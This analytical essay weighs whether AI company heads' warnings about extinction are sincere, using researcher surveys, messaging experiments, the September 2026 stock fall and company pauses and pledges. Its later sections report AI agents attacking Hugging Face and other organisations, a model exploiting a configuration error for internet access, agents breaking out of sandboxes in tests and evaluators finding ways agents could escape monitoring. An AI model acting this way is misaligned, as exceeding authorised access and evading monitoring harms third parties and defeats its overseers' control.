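The usual objection to these surveys is their low response rate. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, suggested that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts is also an interested party to some degree, since it has links to people who worry about existential risk, and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 round.

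If only 30% of all the researchers invited in 2024 would have put the risk at 10% or more, those researchers would have had to reply about 2.4 times as often as the others to make up 51% of respondents. If the true share were 40%, they would have had to reply only about 1.6 times as often, which is easier to believe.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered payment, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to take part out of concern, also gave a median risk estimate of 5%. Some known biases would lower the survey's estimate of the risk. For example, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates but were less likely than average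 to reply.

These arguments make it unlikely that a few committed campaigners produced the result, but they can't rule out a moderate bias. Such a bias would affect the comparison between industry and academia only if worry about AI had a different effect on response rates in the two groups. For example, employees who fear trouble at work might avoid a survey on a sensitive subject, while academics fill it in.

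AI Impacts also concedes that the main question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 10% reflects fear of extinction alone. Surveys that ask about less severe harm get more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if AI developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

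### A possible disaster is not always the main worry

A survey from University College London seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

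The two sides also disagree about whose survey is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both figures can be derived from the same survey, which invited about 99,500 authors. Some 7,600 started it, and the analysis kept 4,260. By the stricter measure, AI Impacts' own 2024 survey had a response rate of 8%.

The main results are compatible, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Among AI Impacts' respondents in 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Quoted alone, the 3% makes the worried company heads look eccentric, and the 51% makes extinction look like the profession's main concern.

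Karanam, who coded most of the answers herself, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share who named existential risk, 3%, was consistent between academia and industry. This agrees with AI Impacts' finding but depends on few people. Industry and government together made up 23% of the sample, so if 3% of them named existential risk, fewer than 30 of the roughly 3,700 people who answered the question were industry researchers who named it.

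O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to asking researchers for probabilities, because it treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. They cite sociological evidence that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If this holds for AI, company researchers might give the same median estimate as academics but with less confidence. That would be consistent with epistemic humility, but neither survey's comparison of industry with academia tests this possibility.

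### Faster progress and mixed feelings

The heads of AI companies differ from other experts more about how fast AI will progress than about how dangerous it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who regularly give forecasts to the Forecasting Research Institute. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that, in one of the panel's main findings, company leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert expects considerably less progress.

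In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098, which shows how much the forecasts depend on the question's wording. Both dates are much later than the company heads' predictions, although the survey and the company heads used different definitions.

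The company heads' early dates fit the shared belief in AI's power, but a company raising billions also has a financial reason to predict fast progress, so the forecasts alone cannot show whether the company heads believe them. Still, expecting faster progress than the experts do is not suspicious in itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought AI would probably manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate prediction, said 2028.

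AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and compared their answers with those of about 1,000 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Two years later, in a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Politico's pollsters questioned them within days of Coxon's resignation, so the figure may partly reflect that week's headlines.

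O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which classed 41% of them as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. The figure for the public was 21%. A worried developer is thus an extreme case of an attitude that is about twice as common among AI scientists as among the public. This is some of the best survey evidence for the shared belief in AI's power, although it concerns risks in general and not only extinction.

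### Counting the staff of frontier companies

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at frontier AI companies. Instead, individuals have made claims about their colleagues. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him alongside Coxon, who made a similar claim about the people building AI. Both know many people who build AI, but they probably talk most to those who share their interest in safety.

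*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a count. It had more than 1,100 signatures at launch and 1,386 later. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about 26% of its roughly 5,300 employees. If they came from several companies with a hypothetical total of 15,000 employees, the share would be about 9%.

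That percentage is a minimum for agreement with the letter, not an estimate of how many employees are worried, because employees chose whether to sign. Those who didn't sign may think the danger is small, but they may also dislike the wording, fear their managers, or never have received the letter. Others may have signed because their friends did. A headcount also includes salespeople and accountants, who might not feel qualified to sign, so the share among researchers could be much higher.

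A signature on a letter also doesn't show how high the signer thinks the risk is. An employee who puts it at 2% could sign because he considers even that far too high, while one who puts it at 20% could refuse because he believes slowing down would help China. The letter also has no comparison group. To learn whether company staff worry more than academics, a researcher would have to offer both groups the same text in the same way and know how many people received it.

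More than a thousand employees supported the letter, so the concern extends well beyond a few executives and press offices. This makes it harder to explain the warnings as a publicity campaign directed from the top.

### How fame can create a link

Most people know the opinions of famous AI developers, not of a random sample. This can make it seem that researchers at AI companies are more worried about AI risk than other researchers, even if working at a company and worrying about risk are unrelated among researchers as a whole.

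In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of 10,000 researchers work at frontier companies, and exactly 20% of researchers both inside and outside those companies are worried about extinction. The example also assumes that working at a frontier company makes a researcher more likely to become famous, that being worried helps a little, and that the combination helps a great deal because journalists like to cover insiders who fear their own product.

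| Group | Researchers | Chance of becoming famous | Famous researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company, worried | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Frontier company, not worried | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| Elsewhere, worried | 1,800 | 1% | 18 |
| Elsewhere, not worried | 7,200 | 0.5% | 36 |

Among the famous researchers, 20 of the 36 at companies (56%) are worried, compared with 18 of the 54 others (33%). A newspaper reader would conclude that company researchers worry much more than their peers, although a survey of all 10,000 researchers would find no difference.

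The result depends on the extra attention that worried insiders get. In the example, company work alone makes fame four times as likely, and worry alone makes it twice as likely. If the two effects multiplied, a worried insider would have a 4% chance of fame instead of 10%. Eight worried insiders would be famous, and worried people would make up 33% of both famous insiders and famous outsiders. If the chance were below 4%, famous insiders would seem less worried than famous outsiders.

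Selection can distort opinion surveys just as strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The surveys were more than two years apart and the wording differed slightly, but much of the gap probably arose because people who fear AI are more likely to attend such an event.

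Selection by fame can explain why people think AI companies are full of frightened researchers, but it cannot explain why the three companies that set the records in Epoch AI's capability data are in the lead. Those records do not depend on press coverage, and the heads of all three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### Cause and the employer's influence

Even a perfect survey that found more worry at frontier companies than elsewhere would not show why. Worried people may seek out those companies, as one would expect from the replacement argument and recruitment incentives. People may also become worried after they join, because they see new models months before anyone else. Or a shared belief in AI's power may lead people both to worry and to choose these jobs. Equal worry inside and outside the companies would be no easier to interpret, since a company could attract frightened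 people and then reassure them.

Employers may also influence respondents' answers. In the University College London survey, opinions varied with the employer's interests on at least one subject, the use of training data. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of respondents in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were especially likely to insist on the creator's explicit permission. The survey found no such gap on existential risk. However, companies gain directly from free training data, and it is less obvious which answer about extinction would suit them.

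*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that university researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field lost credibility because it had promised too much. If academics still give cautious answers for that reason, they could be more worried than the surveys suggest. Employers may also influence answers. In an informal survey of 44 people at organisations concerned with AI risk, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of the risk than the others did, perhaps because pessimists choose to work there or because working there makes people pessimistic.

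Following the same people over time would help separate these possibilities. If researchers who join a frontier company were already more worried than their colleagues, the difference would come from who joins. If their estimates rose or fell after they arrived, the job would be the more likely cause, especially if their former colleagues' estimates stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its panel regularly, although few members are likely to move to a frontier company.

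Such a study should also ask what people want to happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes results from a survey by Field that grouped experts by career and asked when humanity should build AGI, with options from never to as fast as possible. Asking frontier company staff both this question and the extinction question, with anonymity guaranteed, would show how many of them expect a serious chance of disaster and still want to go faster.

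## How audiences, investors and governments react to warnings

Warning about AI risk makes strategic sense for a company only if it can expect to benefit by attracting customers and investors, drawing public attention away from present harms, or prompting rules that hurt its smaller rivals more than itself. Surveys can show how many researchers share a fear, but not whether a company gains by voicing it.

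### What frightening stories do to readers

The best experiments test whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not style.

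Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the second study, it lowered their rating of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. In the larger third study, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably pass the usual test of significance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the 0.42 drop narrowly missed the threshold, so it is weak evidence that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms.

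These experiments weaken the distraction explanation but don't refute it, because their results are about individuals, while many critics worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the studies leave open whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. Parliaments have limited time for legislation, so one danger may displace another on their agenda even if individual readers can worry about both.

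The same studies give the advertising explanation some support. Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The support is limited because customers don't pay for that capability.

In a larger experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data fit a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength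 of the evidence that opinions changed but not the size of the change.

Six other questions asked about AI and human work, including whether AI would match human doctors and teachers and whether participants would prefer AI to them. Taken together, the answers did not shift, and the data were seven times more likely if there was no change than if there was one. The readers thought worse of AI but were no more willing to let it replace their doctor. This counts against Michael Serazio's argument that people who believe AI can wipe out civilisation will trust it with their emails.

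However, the sample was small, and Hou and colleagues had no control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the shift in those answers. They worded the question about society the same way both times, so that result is more reliable.

No published experiment appears to test the central claim of the advertising explanation, that a warning from a company's head makes people more willing to buy from the company or invest in it. A fair test would also need a group that hears the same person boast, for example that AI will cure most diseases. Both statements imply that the technology is powerful, so a cynical founder should choose the warning only if it attracts more customers or investors than the boast.

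Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that bleak predictions put off consumers but help with fundraising, because they suggest that only a few companies can build AI safely. It cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Gallup also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Neither poll shows that the warnings caused these attitudes, since people may dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or don't want a data centre near their homes.

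### Whether fear produces the rules a company wants

Fear increases support for regulation, but also for measures that the companies oppose. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's degree at Oxford. One group read a frightening article, another read a hopeful one about ways to reduce the risk, a third read a mixture, and a control group read no article. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

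All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised it most, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause most, but readers found it less credible. Johanna, who ran the study, advises caution about the results because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

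A company that wanted a regulatory agency but no pause would have little reason to prefer the frightening version of the warning. If, to use invented numbers, a campaign of fear had a 20% chance of producing favourable rules worth 10 to the company and a 5% chance of producing a pause that costs it 50, the company would lose 0.5 on average. If the chance of a pause were only 3%, it would gain 0.5. Scott Alexander's claim that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" therefore depends, for regulatory capture, on small probabilities that no executive can estimate well.

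Warning about extinction is also a poor way to get the public to demand new laws. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports message tests with 1,063 people in which messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI and then stated how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

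In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that persuaded both sides began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to the Hugging Face attack and came to catastrophe only at the end.

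A cynic could answer that extinction is an attractive subject for executives because warnings about it provoke little action. A chief executive who talks about harm to children invites rules for the chatbot his company already sells, while one who talks about extinction sounds responsible at little risk to the business. But a cynic who argues this way has given up the claim that companies use fear to get the rules they want, and is left with the weaker claim that they use it to look good.

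Warnings may also have less effect on the people whose money or votes matter most to a frontier developer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no control group. Still, if investors and officials who follow AI closely respond as those experts did, another warning will do little to increase their concern.

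### The market on 14 September 2026

Warnings about AI and investment in it have risen together, but neither necessarily caused the other. Swoboda and colleagues attribute both increases to ChatGPT. They cite a report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who buy AI shares partly as insurance, because the shares should do well if AI takes over the investors' work. This demand raises share prices, but the risk of extinction offsets part of the increase because investors would not survive to benefit from their gains. In this model, a founder who wanted to raise the price of AI shares would do better to warn about unemployment than about extinction.

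Evidence from real prices is harder to interpret. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether investors demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. The results differ clearly between the four kinds of risk it analyses, so frightening news about AI has no single effect on share prices. The articles also cover much more than executives' warnings.

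A more direct case came in September 2026, when Amodei published his call to slow the development of the most powerful models on Saturday the 12th. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and AI-linked shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday. The figures below come from The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). They differ partly because some describe early trading or the day's low.

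| Share or index | Fall in The Korea Times | Fall in Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 (large, mostly technology companies) | 1.2% | – |
| Philadelphia chip index | 5.1% | – |
| Nvidia | 3.6% | 3% |
| AMD | 5.6% | 4% |
| ASML (makes chip-making machines) | 5.9% | – |
| SoftBank (an OpenAI shareholder) | up to 13.2% | 11% |
| SpaceX | 1.6% | – |

The value of the whole industry fell after Amodei's warning, but he had also proposed that companies slow down, which would reduce demand for chips. Steve Sosnick, a market analyst at Interactive Brokers, worried about "a rethink of AI spending", not about a catastrophe. Investors may therefore have been reacting to the proposed slowdown more than to the claim that AI could kill people, so the fall may be only weak evidence against the advertising explanation.

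Most of the companies whose shares fell furthest were also not the ones giving the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded, so no share price shows whether investors thought more or less of them. SoftBank's share price is an indirect guide to investors' view of OpenAI, but Altman had just ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year. Investors who hoped to profit from a listing therefore had reason to sell SoftBank shares whatever they thought about the danger of AI.

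Other news was affecting the market. The Korea Times mentions that bond yields were at their highest in years, which made borrowing more expensive for an industry that increasingly relies on debt. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic earlier in the month, and a few days later the company published a report on how people had used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations and fraud.

Economists usually estimate an event's effect on a share price by subtracting the movement they would have expected without it. In the early figures, Nvidia was down 3.6% and the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.2%. If Nvidia normally moves as far as the index, 2.4 points of its fall need a separate explanation, but if it normally moves twice as far, only 1.2 points do. Amodei's essay probably also helped push the index down, in which case the subtraction removes some of the essay's own effect.

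Traders seem to have been unsure how long the fall would last. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* reports that some chip shares recovered or rose later in the day. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* notes that none of the companies had named a future model it would delay. Even a pause might not have cost the industry much, since companies could keep serving customers with their current models. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models could slow growth, but not by much.

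### Two planned share offerings

Both companies had particular reason to care what investors thought that week. Anthropic was preparing to go public. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic reportedly disclosed its second profitable quarter in a row, with revenue above $11.5 billion. Nvidia was also reportedly discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

A suspicious reader could see the essay and the profits as a single pitch that the technology is almost too powerful to control and that the company controlling it best is making money. But a company about to sell shares does not usually ask its whole industry to improve its products more slowly. However, the proposal would hurt a company that already had strong models and paying customers less than one still trying to catch up. The timing therefore fits a sincere warning and a self-serving one about equally well.

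Altman told *Fortune* that this was an "ill-advised moment" for a listing and ruled one out for OpenAI that year. The decision is hard to explain as advertising for the shares, since it kept them off the market when publicity was greatest. But it may have been a small sacrifice, because the plans were only tentative and a chief executive might sensibly put off a listing soon after his company's agents had attacked another business.

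The share prices don't establish what either man intended, because marketing can backfire and an honest warning can bring in business. What the two could have expected beforehand is a more useful guide. By September 2026 they had seen polls in which most voters did not view AI positively, and they could guess that proposing a slowdown would lower suppliers' share prices. They had less reason to expect that a warning would hurt their own fundraising.

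### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

Amodei could also have expected a hostile reception from the American government. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that takes his side. In May 2025 Sacks had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence and must have an agenda.

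By August 2026, Sacks was attacking a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. He compared it to the queue at an American driving licence office and predicted that it would let China win and end in "pure regulatory capture". The comparison to a queue weakens the charge of capture, because a long queue would also delay Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which release new models often. The charge is stronger if the main burden is the fixed cost of approval, which hurts start-ups most.

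The White House responded to Amodei's essay within two days. In a 14 September post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel. Vice President JD Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Ten days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

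Some financial analysts shared Vance's suspicion. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation, control its content and so prevent competition. Neither he nor Vance offered evidence of such a plan. The behaviour that puzzled Vance also has a possible innocent explanation. A company that fears AI but expects its rivals to carry on if it stops would also want the government to restrain everyone.

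If the companies wanted to capture regulation, warning the Trump administration was a poor way to do it, because its officials already suspected them of trying. The companies might still have hoped to persuade Congress, state governments or a later president. 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, cites *The Washington Post* as saying that Democrats were already using Trump's resistance to regulation against him in the midterm elections. The administration's rejection in September therefore doesn't show whether the warnings would eventually lead to rules, or whom those rules would favour.

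Chinese state media also distrusted Amodei, accusing him of Cold War tactics, and the headline of the report on 凤凰网 featured Vance's Trojan horse comparison. Amodei's Chinese critics suspected him of trying to hold back China, while his American critics thought his target was smaller American companies. He had told CBS News that the biggest practical obstacle to a coordinated slowdown was uncertainty about whether China would take part. If he meant his proposal, suspicion in both countries made it harder to carry out.

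## What the companies did: releases, pauses, pledges and lobbying

A chief executive gives up almost nothing by warning about extinction in an interview, whether or not he believes it. An act is better evidence than a statement if someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. Economists call this a costly signal. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 by arguing that a degree could show employers that a worker was able even if it taught her nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people.

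How much a company's act shows about its leaders' sincerity depends on what the company gave up and whether outside pressure would have led to the same act anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a company head sincerely fears a catastrophe. If 90% of sincere heads and 80% of insincere ones would sign a public statement, a signature raises that probability to only 53%. If 40% of sincere heads and 10% of insincere ones would postpone a profitable model, a postponement raises it to 80%. But if a scandal would make 90% of both groups postpone the model, a postponement leaves the probability at 50%.

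### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI delayed some of its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked. It stopped research experiments in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing power that the monitored models used.

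The largest run started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A few days later the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, although it had concluded that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

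OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. After Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the company said in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

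All these measures took time or reduced sales, but none of them required a fear of extinction. A company whose software has attacked strangers' computers has ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair it, so a chief executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense would probably have paused too. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

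The pauses are consistent with epistemic humility, because they followed new evidence of danger. But they ended within days or weeks, once OpenAI had strengthened its security and monitoring. Nobody had yet established whether developers can control much more capable systems.

### Anthropic's pledge and its speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the replacement argument, which holds that if one developer pauses, others will take its place. It also shows why a pledge is weak evidence of what a company will do until the company has to act on it, since the company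 can withdraw it before then.

Anthropic was meanwhile improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a November estimate by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. METR had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

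According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It finished the last of them in September or October, around the time Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

Most of the year METR measured came before 12 September, when Amodei called on companies to slow down together, so the timing is not as bad as it looks. The report is more awkward for Anthropic because of its rewritten policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

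Anthropic had invited the study, which might count as acting against its own interest, since the headlines contrasted its speed with its chief executive's advice. But the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's defence that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons can be true, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more.

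### A six-week delay

On 30 November, after its shares had begun trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

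The company is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work, but not to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

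Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is reasonable, since a record-setting model has typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks. The delay has a smaller effect on Anthropic's own speed. A company moving at twice its former pace would still average almost 1.8 times that pace over the year, even if all its progress stopped for six weeks.

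Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Though hostile, the article also reports Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, soon before the hold. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models and say they mean to moderate the pace of development, not stop it.

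Anthropic still faced some outside pressure. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and several had promised to investigate technology companies. Investors didn't punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). But no law required the delay, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on rivals also delaying. It is better evidence of sincere concern than the summer pauses, although waiting six weeks is easier for a company that believes it is ahead than for one that is behind.

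### What outside evaluators can see

In September both Amodei and Altman promised that independent evaluators would work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Keeping this promise is risky for the companies, because evaluators may find embarrassing problems or take trade secrets to a rival. Such access would also be a large change from earlier practice. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on some passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and written answers to METR's questions.

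OpenAI had given outside evaluators a closer look at its monitoring system in a pilot that ended in August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found ways agents could have escaped monitoring. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

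After the September promises, the companies and the evaluators had to agree on who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One of the two sources said Anthropic had become more open in some of its talks by 8 October.

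The resulting arrangements differ widely. The table combines details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | Access or subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No veto on findings about risk; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
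| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Public reporting after redactions |
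| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to what Amodei promised, although METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that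 assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

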